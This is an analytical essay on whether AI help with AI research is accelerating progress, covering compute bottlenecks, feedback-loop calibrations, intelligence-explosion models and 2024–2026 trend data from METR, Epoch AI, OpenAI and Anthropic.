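Companies already train at enormous scale, so if an AI system discovered something as important as the transformer today, its developer would get a large gain immediately. Fixed compute would only stop that gain from growing. The evidence is also limited, because Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million parameters and extrapolated to the far larger models of 2023. They did not test training data, which may also matter more at large scale, and they left out reinforcement learning and the reasoning models that arrived later. They cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute.

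Their results do suggest a problem with replacing large experiments with small ones. Before Chinchilla, developers used a different rule for dividing compute between model size and data. It was wrong partly because its inventors had derived it from small models, where the two rules are about equally efficient. The difference appears only at larger scales. Agents that rely on small experiments could make similar mistakes, or reject a method that helps only large models. Small experiments are still useful, though. The transformer was already far better than the LSTM in the smallest comparison, so agents would have chosen the better design, while greatly underestimating its value.

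### If compute grows more slowly

Compute growth only has to slow to affect a forecast. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) asked what would happen to METR's time horizon if compute grew more slowly. In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and efficiency improves only through experiment compute. Because both the horizon and OpenAI's total research and development compute grew exponentially until 2025, the model implies that their growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute eventually halves that of the horizon.

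Whitfill and colleagues estimated future compute from OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, in which growth stays near its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. AI would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2029 if the old trend continued, but in 2033 with the slowdown. It would reach an 80% success rate seven years later than the trend implies.

More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the remaining progress happens after the slowdown. If growth halves in 2028, a milestone due in 2030 on the original trend arrives two years late, and one due in 2033 arrives five years late. The delays are longer still if extra compute has diminishing returns. In a version of the model that allows for this, the delay for week-long tasks rises from two years to seven.

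As a check, Whitfill and colleagues looked at two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models were trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute. Doubling training compute lengthened the horizon by about 37%, with similar results in both families. This supports the claim that compute lengthens horizons when methods stay the same, but it doesn't test the more contentious assumption that better methods depend only on compute, which rules out any acceleration from AI labour.

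Whitfill and colleagues relax that assumption in an appendix, using Ho and Whitfill's weight of 0.67 on labour. If compute grew half as fast while OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year, the horizon's growth rate would fall by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because the number of human staff grows slowly, but AI labour could grow much faster.

Their formula also gives the amount of AI labour needed to cancel a slowdown in compute growth. Suppose compute had been growing fourfold a year and slowed to twofold. To keep the horizon on its old trend in the long run, total research labour would have to grow about 6.7-fold a year instead of 1.6-fold. This assumes an elasticity of 1 between labour and compute. If the elasticity were lower, labour would have to grow faster, and if it were near zero, no increase would be enough.

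*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) predicted that limits on compute would slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, and that more investment in algorithms would partly offset the slowdown. It also predicted that AI would automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, which would let AI complete month-long tasks sooner.

### How fast compute is growing now

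Compute is still growing quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Josh You and colleagues that the world's total AI chip capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. It also reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute for all purposes in 2026, roughly three times its total compute budget for 2025.

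This growth supports the existing trend, and AI labour can add to it if labour and compute are even moderate substitutes. The growth would not help much if Whitfill and Wu's frontier version is correct. A company that quadruples both its compute for experiments and the size of its largest training run can still run only as many near-frontier experiments as before. To run more, it has to increase its compute for experiments faster than the compute it uses to train the models it releases. OpenAI may have done this with GPT-5, which Epoch AI believes took less compute to train than GPT-4.5 but probably more to develop once experiments are included.

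The build-out of computing power may become harder to sustain. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute is not used by the leading developers, so their compute could grow faster than the world total for a while if they took a larger share. But it says continued scaling would require the overall build-out to accelerate, when capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Local opposition is another obstacle. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that at least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

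A computing shortage matters more for longer-range forecasts. Under OpenAI's 2025 projections, its compute grows at close to the old rate until about 2028, so a shortage is unlikely to cancel much of AI's help in a forecast for 2027. A forecast for 2032 has to allow for several years of slower growth, during which AI labour would need to keep multiplying just to keep AI progress on its old trend.

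## A calculation of whether the feedback sustains itself

Limited compute caps what a given amount of AI labour can achieve, but each better generation of models adds to that labour and so helps produce the next. If this effect grew with each generation, progress would keep accelerating even after companies stopped hiring staff and buying chips. If it shrank, the feedback would still speed up progress, but only by a limited amount.

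Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining when AI systems alone can keep speeding up progress, with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. This is a weaker condition than an intelligence explosion, which they define as capability becoming infinite in finite time. Full automation doesn't guarantee a self-sustaining acceleration, because in their models fully automated research can still slow down if the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than the automated researchers' ability. The mathematician I. J. Good, by contrast, wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion.

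### Three responses in a loop

The calculation traces an improvement in algorithmic efficiency around the loop, using three elasticities.

- The return to research, *r*, is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%.
- The effort response, *m*, is the percentage by which research effort rises when AI capability rises by 1%.
- The capability response, *c*, is the percentage by which capability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%.

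Their product, *x* = *r* × *m* × *c*, measures the strength of the loop. The acceleration is self-sustaining if *x* is above 1.

Suppose *x* is 0.5 and researchers find a way to make training 10% more efficient. The resulting models do better research, which eventually adds another 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, for a total of about 20%. If *x* is 1.2, the additions keep growing, from 12% to 14.4% and so on, and the total has no limit.

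The return to research takes account of diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues start from a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones, in which algorithmic efficiency *A* improves at the rate

*R*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

where *R* is research effort. Whitfill and Wu use the same equation, with φ in place of 1 − β, so a higher β means that improvements get harder to find more quickly. Efficiency can grow at a steady percentage rate only if *R*^λ grows as fast as *A*^β, which makes the return to research equal to λ/β. It also equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort, so economists can estimate it without knowing λ or β separately.

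### The calibration

Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate by Anson Ho and others that the compute needed to pretrain a model of a given ability falls by two thirds each year, which means that efficiency triples. They assume that research effort also triples each year, because staff numbers at leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Since efficiency and research effort grow at the same rate, the return to research is about 1.

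They measure capability as the exponential of the ECI, so each extra point multiplies capability by about 2.7. Across models, the ECI rises by about 4.5 points when training compute doubles, which gives a capability response of about 6.5. This assumes that better algorithms raise capability in the same way as more compute, which may not hold because Gundlach and colleagues found that some methods work best at large scale.

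With *r* at 1 and *c* at 6.5, the loop sustains itself if *m* is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

There is almost no direct evidence about the effort response. For a rough estimate, Cunningham and colleagues start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If AI's help rose from nothing to the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in the spring of 2026, effort grew by about 9% per point (the natural logarithm of 4, divided by 16). That makes *x* about 0.56, well short of 1, and they think the fourfold figure is very likely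 too high.

The whole 16 points correspond to about 12 times as much effective compute. If the return to research is 1, AI would have had to multiply research effort by 12 over that span to sustain the acceleration, but even its users reported only a fourfold gain. Anthropic's staff reported a twelvefold gain in October, but the polls were informal and the model was a newer one that probably scores more than 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

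In a note for METR, two members of the group, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They say the most uncertain link is how much an increase in capability speeds up algorithmic progress. They also say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### How far the inputs could move the answer

Staff in the survey reported how much more individuals produced, but the model's input is the increase in total research effort, which also includes compute for experiments. If labour has a weight of 0.55, as in Redwood Research's estimate, quadrupling it raises total effort only 2.1-fold. The effort response falls to 4.8% per point and *x* to about 0.31. Ignoring compute and assuming that staff were only twice as productive gives a similar result.

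Cunningham and colleagues also suggest estimating the effort response from spending. If companies divide their budgets efficiently, the effort response equals the share of research spending that goes to running AI models, multiplied by the value of an extra ECI point relative to running more copies. Older studies imply that one point is worth roughly 15% to 30% more computing for running models. If running models takes 10% of research spending, the effort response is 1.5% to 3%. To reach the threshold, that share would have to be at least half. No company has published the share, and the estimate of a point's value combines studies that used different tasks and models.

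Other changes to the inputs make the loop stronger. The 9% is an average over 16 points, and AI's help probably grew faster towards the end. If all of the fourfold gain came in the last eight points, the response over those points was 17%, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the response to be rising, because the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

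A forecaster therefore needs to know how much the latest increase in capability sped up research. Cunningham and colleagues call for randomized trials to measure this, and METR's pilot comparing Opus 4.6 with Fable 5 is a small example. A 1.8-fold speed-up across all research would exceed the threshold if the models were less than about four ECI points apart. But the pilot tested a single, easily scored task, so it can't show how much total research effort rose.

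The return to research could also be well above 1. The estimate that efficiency triples each year covers only pretraining. For the whole process of building a model, Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of 3.5-fold and tenfold a year. The tenfold estimate would raise the return to research to 2.1 and cut the threshold to about 7% per point, so even a steady 9% would be enough. But that estimate is hard to reconcile with the rest of the calibration, in which Anthropic's models took more than a year to gain 16 points, or 12 times the effective compute. If algorithms alone had improved tenfold a year, training compute could hardly have grown.

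Research effort, the other term in the ratio, may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models rose 100-fold over six months. If this use accounted for 5% of research spending and kept growing at that pace, total effort would grow about 4.5-fold a year and the return to research would be about 0.7. Cunningham and colleagues keep the threefold figure because their estimate of efficiency growth also predates the boom in coding agents.

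The table shows the loop strength under several of these assumptions.

| Assumption | Return to research | Effort response per ECI point | Loop strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold gain over 16 points | 1 | 8.7% | 0.56 |
| Twofold gain over 16 points | 1 | 4.3% | 0.28 |
| Fourfold gain, with labour weighted at 0.55 | 1 | 4.8% | 0.31 |
| Running models takes 10% of research spending | 1 | 1.5% to 3% | 0.10 to 0.20 |
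| Fourfold gain, all in the last eight points | 1 | 17% | 1.13 |
| Fourfold gain, with efficiency growing tenfold a year | 2.1 | 8.7% | 1.18 |
| Twofold gain, with efficiency growing tenfold a year | 2.1 | 4.3% | 0.59 |

Most cases stay below 1, and both exceptions require the full fourfold gain. But the calibration leaves out other loops. Better models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and data. AI can also make models cheaper to run, so the same chips support more AI researchers. Either loop could push the total above 1 even if the main loop alone is below 1. Cunningham and colleagues expect the financial loop to work more slowly. They also read METR's NanoGPT test, where agents' gains flattened after a few thousand dollars of spending, as a sign that extra AI researchers currently add little.

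### Other estimates of the return to research

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson had estimated the same ratio in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They consider a future in which AI does all AI research on a fixed stock of hardware. Doubling software quality then doubles the effective research workforce, so whether progress accelerates depends only on the return to research.

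They illustrate this with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite after eight months.

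The best evidence Eth and Davidson found was an Epoch AI estimate for computer vision, where each doubling of cumulative research effort had produced about 1.4 doublings of efficiency, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other kinds of software ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems. Because these figures leave out many improvements in what models can do, Eth and Davidson raised their best guess for AI software to between 1 and 4. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had growing amounts of compute for experiments, which the researchers in their scenario would not have.

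Cunningham and colleagues' value of 1 is in the middle of that range, but the range is wide enough to reverse their conclusion. With the same fourfold gain, a return of 0.5 gives a loop strength of 0.28, and a return of 2 gives 1.13. Part of the difference comes from how effort is measured. The computer vision estimate counts only researchers, whereas Cunningham and colleagues also count compute for experiments. When compute grows faster than the number of researchers, leaving it out credits each researcher with too much of the progress.

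### The effect of a loop below the threshold

A forecast can be too low even if the acceleration doesn't sustain itself. The following extension of Cunningham and colleagues' model illustrates this. It is not one of their results, and it assumes that all three elasticities stay constant.

Let *g*₀ be the long-run growth rate of algorithmic efficiency without feedback, when human labour and other outside inputs drive all the growth in research effort. With feedback, rising capability adds to research effort as well. If training compute is constant, this adds *x* times the growth in efficiency, so the new growth rate *g* satisfies

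*g* = *g*₀ + *xg*, and therefore *g* = *g*₀ / (1 − *x*)

A fourfold gain over 16 points puts *x* at about 0.56 and multiplies long-run growth by about 2.3, while a twofold gain puts *x* at about 0.28 and multiplies it by about 1.4. The feedback doesn't sustain itself in either case, so if outside inputs stopped growing, *g*₀ would fall to zero and growth would eventually fade. But outside inputs are growing quickly, and a forecaster who ignored the feedback would underestimate long-run growth by a factor of about 2.3 in the first case and 1.4 in the second.

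If training compute also grows, larger models do better research too, and the same factor applies to all growth in effective compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. With a yearly tripling of efficiency and a capability response of 6.5, that implies about 17 ECI points a year without feedback. A twofold gain from AI would eventually raise this to about 23 points a year, and a fourfold gain to about 39.

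Actual progress would lag behind these long-run rates because extra research effort takes time to produce better algorithms. The table shows how growth in efficiency would respond if efficiency had been tripling every year, the feedback then began suddenly and training compute stayed constant. The speed of the response depends on λ. If λ is 1, doubling research effort doubles the rate at which researchers find improvements. If λ is 0.5, doubling effort raises that rate by only about 40%, because researchers duplicate more of each other's work.

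| Time since feedback began | Twofold gain, λ = 0.5 | Twofold gain, λ = 1 | Fourfold gain, λ = 0.5 | Fourfold gain, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 2 years | 1.2 times | 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.0 times |
| 5 years | 1.4 times | 1.4 times | 2.1 times | 2.3 times |

The equation also ignores the months companies need to train new models and put them to work. The elasticities could fall as agents use up the easier improvements, or as chips for experiments run short. A trend line fitted to data from 2025 and 2026 already includes some of the feedback, so applying the whole factor to it would overcorrect.

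Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, makes the same point with a different model. His equivalent of the loop strength is a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease:

*R* = χ*a* / σ

Here *a* is the potential gain in research productivity from a more capable AI, χ is the fraction of that gain left after testing, training and deployment, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. If a company's agents produce many good ideas but it can test only a few, *a* is high and χ is low. Each improvement leads to a larger one in the next generation of AI if *R* is above 1, and to a smaller one if *R* is below 1.

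Burtsev simulated the time until AI reaches two milestones, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence, which he placed 50% and 80% of the way to a fixed ceiling on capability. He chose the pace of progress without feedback so that AGI would arrive in 2050, roughly in line with expert surveys. No data determine the strength of the feedback, so the results show only how the model behaves.

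| Feedback | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | 96.0 |
| Always below the threshold | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| Slightly above the threshold for a time | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| Far above the threshold for a time | 4.5 | 5.0 |

In the second row, the reproduction number never exceeds about 0.18, yet AGI arrives nearly three years early and superintelligence 22 years early. The effect is larger for the later milestone because the gains have longer to accumulate. Extrapolating the same trend could therefore give a nearly correct forecast for next year but a badly wrong long-range forecast.

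Burtsev also shows that the speed of progress is a poor guide to whether progress amplifies itself. More staff or money can speed up progress without changing the reproduction number, and a system that has just crossed the threshold may look for some time like one that is growing normally. He recommends measuring whether each improvement in AI's research ability makes the next one easier to achieve, instead of relying on the slope of a capability chart.

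### How long each cycle takes

In the simplest equations for this feedback, any loop stronger than 1 makes capability infinite by a definite date. The philosopher Toby Ord finds in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that this result depends on treating improvement as continuous. Real improvements come in cycles, because a company has to develop a better system before that system can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of a cycle the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of cycles fit into any period, and capability stays finite however much each cycle adds.

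In an old thought experiment by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AIs that do research double the speed of computers in two years. Running on the faster computers, they think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. If this pattern continued, computer speed would reach infinity after four years. But if no doubling can take less than three months, the doublings stop getting faster after the fourth one. Speed then grows 16-fold a year, which is extremely fast but still ordinary exponential growth.

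Ord expects a similar pattern in AI research, with growth moving from a human-driven exponential to a much faster machine-driven one, then levelling off later. He notes that cycles range from seconds for changes to the software around a model to months for pretraining and decades for some chip-making technology. The shortest cycles affect only a small part of the system, so he expects their gains to run out quickly unless the slower parts improve too.

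Eth and Davidson think developers could shorten training. If algorithms became 30 times as efficient, a company could use a factor of three of that gain to cut a two-month training run to 20 days, and the remaining factor of ten to train a more powerful model. This could postpone the limit that Ord describes, but would remove it only if cycles could keep shrinking towards zero, which he considers highly unlikely.

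Cycle length also limits how fast a self-amplifying process can diverge from a forecast. In Burtsev's model, if the reproduction number is 1.5 and improvements take six months to produce better research, the effect of an improvement takes at least about ten months to double, no matter how much money or staff a company adds.

Ord also argues that a loop strength measured today, in calculations like Cunningham and colleagues', is evidence about the near future but can't show whether an explosion will follow, even if it's above 1. Whether one follows depends on how the loop behaves at levels of capability AI hasn't reached. If the measured strength is close to 1, small measurement errors also lead to opposite predictions. He adds that AI could be dangerous without an explosion, because if it made research ten times as fast, the world would get a decade of progress every year.

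### Narrow and broad acceleration

The loop requires only that AI get better at AI research, so other abilities could improve much more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration and think it is more likely in the near term than a broad one, because AI improves fastest at work that a computer can check, such as software and mathematics. Forecasts of coding scores could then be far too low even if forecasts of AI's effect on the wider economy were about right.

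Even a narrow acceleration may be temporary if AI helps with only some parts of building a model. If training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them, Amdahl's law limits the total gain in efficiency to a factor of two. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. A forecaster who treated it as a new trend would overestimate future progress.

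The choice of measure could also exaggerate an acceleration. METR's time horizon reflects how long a model can work before it fails, and Ord points out that this horizon could go to infinity if a model became perfectly reliable on the kinds of task METR uses. Such a model might still lack creativity or be slow to learn from new examples.

A related weakness affects models in which AI improves only by becoming cheaper to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that in the standard model, a large enough crowd of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper therefore separates efficiency, meaning how much research AI produces per unit of compute on tasks it can already do, from capability, meaning the share of research tasks it can do at all. If the remaining tasks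 require abilities that current AI systems lack, running more copies of them won't complete the feedback loop. Ord sees the same gap, but he regards models based on efficiency alone as something of a lower bound on how fast progress could become, because AI systems doing research could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

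## Whether the trend lines have already bent

If AI's help with research already had a large effect, the measures that forecasters extrapolate should be rising faster than before. METR's time horizon and the ECI both began rising faster, but the clearest change came in 2024, when AI could do very little research. It is harder to tell whether they have sped up again since late 2025, because METR's older tests are too easy for the newest models and companies have kept some of their best models private.

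### METR's time horizon

METR estimates a model's horizon by giving the model tasks of many lengths, fitting a curve of its success rate against the logarithm of task length, and finding the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR (2026) notes that the horizon is commonly misread as the length of time a model can work on its own.

In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates based on 228 tasks instead of 170. The table shows how the doubling time depends on the task set and the year the data start. For the longest period, METR used its old estimates for three early models it had not retested.

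| Start of data | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The doubling time of METR's time horizons gets shorter when the trend is measured from a later start date, which suggests that growth sped up. But the estimates depend heavily on which tasks METR includes. The new tasks lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper even though the models were the same. METR's confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days.

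Later estimates of the doubling time are about four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives that figure for METR's original chart, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives it too. In May 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute put the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months. These estimates and the earlier one of 89 days use different methods, periods or success rates, so the difference does not mean that growth slowed after January. Four months is also close to METR's own figure for the period since 2023.

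In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its use of regularization, a statistical technique that stops a fitted curve from following a few data points too closely. The correction cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on older ones. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, so it sets the trend back by roughly a month and leaves most of the speed-up in place.

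The more serious problem is that recent models fail too few of the tasks. If a model completes nearly all of them, there is little evidence of the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50%, so the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. For Claude Opus 4.5, the estimate was 5.3 hours, with a range from 2.8 to 12.2. That range covers about two doublings, or eight months of progress at the recent rate. Estimates for stronger models are even less certain, and METR treats values above 16 hours as unreliable on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

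*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that METR's estimates can show a trend over several years but not a change over a few months. Its example is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out 15 months after GPT-4 and was obviously more capable, yet the ranges for the two models overlap substantially.

METR responded to the shortage of hard tasks in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that needs judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

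The old trend was already exponential, so continued exponential growth is better evidence against a slowdown than for a new acceleration. The weak results on judgement also mean that the horizon may be a poor measure of the parts of research that people still do.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Growth in the best ECI score sped up earlier, and by more, than growth in METR's horizon. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. It estimates that growth in METR's horizon sped up by about 40% in October 2024. A forecaster who extended the ECI's old rate from April 2024 would have predicted a gain of about 16 points over two years, while the new rate gives about 30.

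The index has risen at roughly the new rate since. Epoch AI scored GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. So far the line has one clear bend and is fairly straight on either side of it.

That description partly depends on Epoch AI's methods. The slow early rate is based partly on its scores for models from before 2023, which are very uncertain. Epoch AI also notes that its work on detecting accelerations looks for a single break in the trend, although real accelerations may be more continuous. If the rate had risen gradually from 2023 to 2025, a search for one break could still find a sudden change in the middle.

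*General capability* questions whether equal gains in ECI represent equal gains in ability. The size of an ECI point depends on modelling assumptions, just as an IQ rise from 85 to 100 need not represent the same gain in ability as one from 115 to 130. The post adds that researchers choose what to benchmark partly based on what models can do. If they keep writing benchmarks for skills that models are just beginning to acquire, scores can climb quickly even when general ability does not.

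Other measures make it less likely that the bend is only a quirk of the ECI. Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. But all three rely heavily on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

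### What caused the speed-up in 2024

AI's help with research is unlikely to have caused the speedup, mainly because of the timing. The ECI began rising faster months before Anthropic previewed Claude Code and its engineers began to merge more code. A year after the speedup began, AI was still slowing down the programmers in METR's trial. AI may have helped in ways that studies of programmers miss, such as by generating training data, but that help would have had to increase very suddenly to nearly double the rate of progress.

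Epoch AI points instead to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to developers' growing use of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training reinforces its successful attempts. For the three measures that accelerated, the best fit was two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others.

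Two lines of this kind would produce a single bend in the overall trend, when reasoning models became the best available. If AI were contributing more and more to AI research, the trend should instead get steeper year after year. The ECI's steady rise since 2024 fits a single bend better, although two and a half years of data cannot rule out gradual acceleration.

Higher spending is another possible cause, but spending bends a trend only if it grows faster than before or pays for something new. Training compute had been growing quickly for years, so the old trend already included the effect of that growth. Reinforcement learning, however, was a new use for the money. Developers could increase it very quickly while it used a small share of their compute, but once that share is large, it can grow only about as fast as total compute. If the 2024 speed-up came from this shift, progress could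 slow again even if AI helps research as much as before, and a forecast based on the years since 2024 could be too high.

### More automation at OpenAI

AI's help is a much more plausible cause of any change in 2026, when companies began to use agents heavily. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by October the company's median researcher was using $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that agents were doing 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher every day, 11 times as much as in May. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, although Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) notes that more compute had also become available.

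Progress has not sped up to match. OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year for Epoch AI's version since late 2024, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

In September 2026, the writer Ramez Naam argued that companies were automating more of their research without making faster progress. He interpreted OpenAI's first set of internal figures as showing that the length of real research task its agents could handle had stayed at about 15 minutes. In November, after OpenAI had published more data, he estimated in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He raised OpenAI's figure to allow for faulty tools and for instructions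 that were ambiguous or impossible to carry out. He now says that the length of task OpenAI's agents could handle grew between June and October, but far more slowly than METR's trend would predict.

An estimate based on the ECI and METR's results gives a horizon 33 times as long as the one Naam finds at OpenAI. Part of the gap arises because benchmark tasks tend to have a clear goal and an automatic score, and part because the people METR timed were skilled but not specialists in each task. A specialist may be up to ten times as fast. These differences matter a great deal for judging what agents can do today, but less for the slope of the trend, which would be the same if the gap were always a factor of 33.

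Naam's argument therefore depends on growth, and OpenAI's figures appear to be rising. Between March and October, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

Both readings can be right because they use different success rates. The table's figures come from fitting a curve like METR's to OpenAI's four percentages, treating the two groups of tasks as if they took 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

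| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

This is a rough calculation, and the 80% horizons are extrapolated to tasks much shorter than those in the data. On these figures, OpenAI's agents now complete many more long tasks but have become only slightly more reliable on short ones. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's trend, while the 80% horizon would take about a year and a half to double. For AI research, the 50% figure is more relevant where checking an agent's work is quick, and the 80% figure where mistakes have serious consequences or are hard to spot.

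The tasks that researchers delegated also changed during those months, and OpenAI warns that this may account for some of the improvement. Researchers may have learned which jobs suit agents, which would exaggerate the gain, or started handing over harder jobs as the models improved, which would hide some of it.

### How large an effect to expect

Survey answers from OpenAI's own staff suggest a modest effect on the index. The company asked 101 research employees how much of their team's headcount they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months and, separately, how much of its compute. The median answers were 40% of headcount and 30% of compute.

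Redwood Research's exponents allow a rough conversion of these answers into speed. Losing 40% of its labour would slow a team's progress in methods to about 76% of its normal pace, so if the team would give up that much labour to keep its agents, the agents make this progress about 1.3 times as fast. Losing 30% of its compute would slow it to 85%, so agents that the team would keep at that price make it about 1.2 times as fast. If better methods account for two thirds of AI progress, agents make overall progress about 1.1 to 1.2 times as fast. An index that would rise by 14 points a year without agents would rise by 15.6 to 17 with them.

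OpenAI's figure of 16.4 falls within that range, but this is weak support. The answers are guesses about a hypothetical trade, the 14-point trend already includes some help from AI, and the two versions of the index may cover different models and benchmarks. Much of the work that agents did over the summer was also too recent to have affected a finished model by October.

AI's help could also be making up for a slowdown elsewhere, as in the invented example where weaker inputs hid most of an acceleration. If agents make progress 1.2 times as fast and the index still rises by 14 points a year, everything else contributes only about 11.7 points. A loss of two or three points a year would be hard to detect directly. METR's investigation at Anthropic gives some evidence against such a slowdown. thezvi reports that METR saw no signs that algorithms, compute or data would seriously hold back progress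 over the following 12 months. But METR's view of these limits changed several times as it received more information, and it was not confident in the conclusion.

### Signs of a second acceleration at Anthropic

The strongest case that progress has sped up again comes from Anthropic. In an essay on 12 September 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI was starting to improve itself across the industry. According to KSL, he urged developers to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Amodei has seen models that outsiders have not, but his statement does not include an estimate of how much faster progress had become. In November, his colleague Sam McCandlish wrote more cautiously that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much".

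In November, METR found that Anthropic's scores on the company's own version of the ECI were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Random noise is unlikely to explain the speed-up, since the interval excludes an unchanged rate. But the interval doesn't account for a poor choice of index or baseline, and Infobae reports that METR had doubts about both. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and Anthropic's progress during the baseline period, 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually slow.

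Naam thinks much of the apparent acceleration came from Anthropic catching up with its competitors. A company that starts behind can improve faster than the leaders for a while without speeding up progress in the best available models. This would explain why Anthropic's scores rose at nearly twice their old rate while Epoch AI's index, which follows the best models from any company, stayed close to its trend.

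Conversely, a total can start growing faster even if none of its parts does. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Combined revenue grew faster because Anthropic made up more of it, so the faster growth is not good evidence that AI itself is improving faster.

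Naam also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. They leave open how much of the acceleration came from AI. Their finding can fit with METR's finding that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, because spending also goes to staff, data and experiments.

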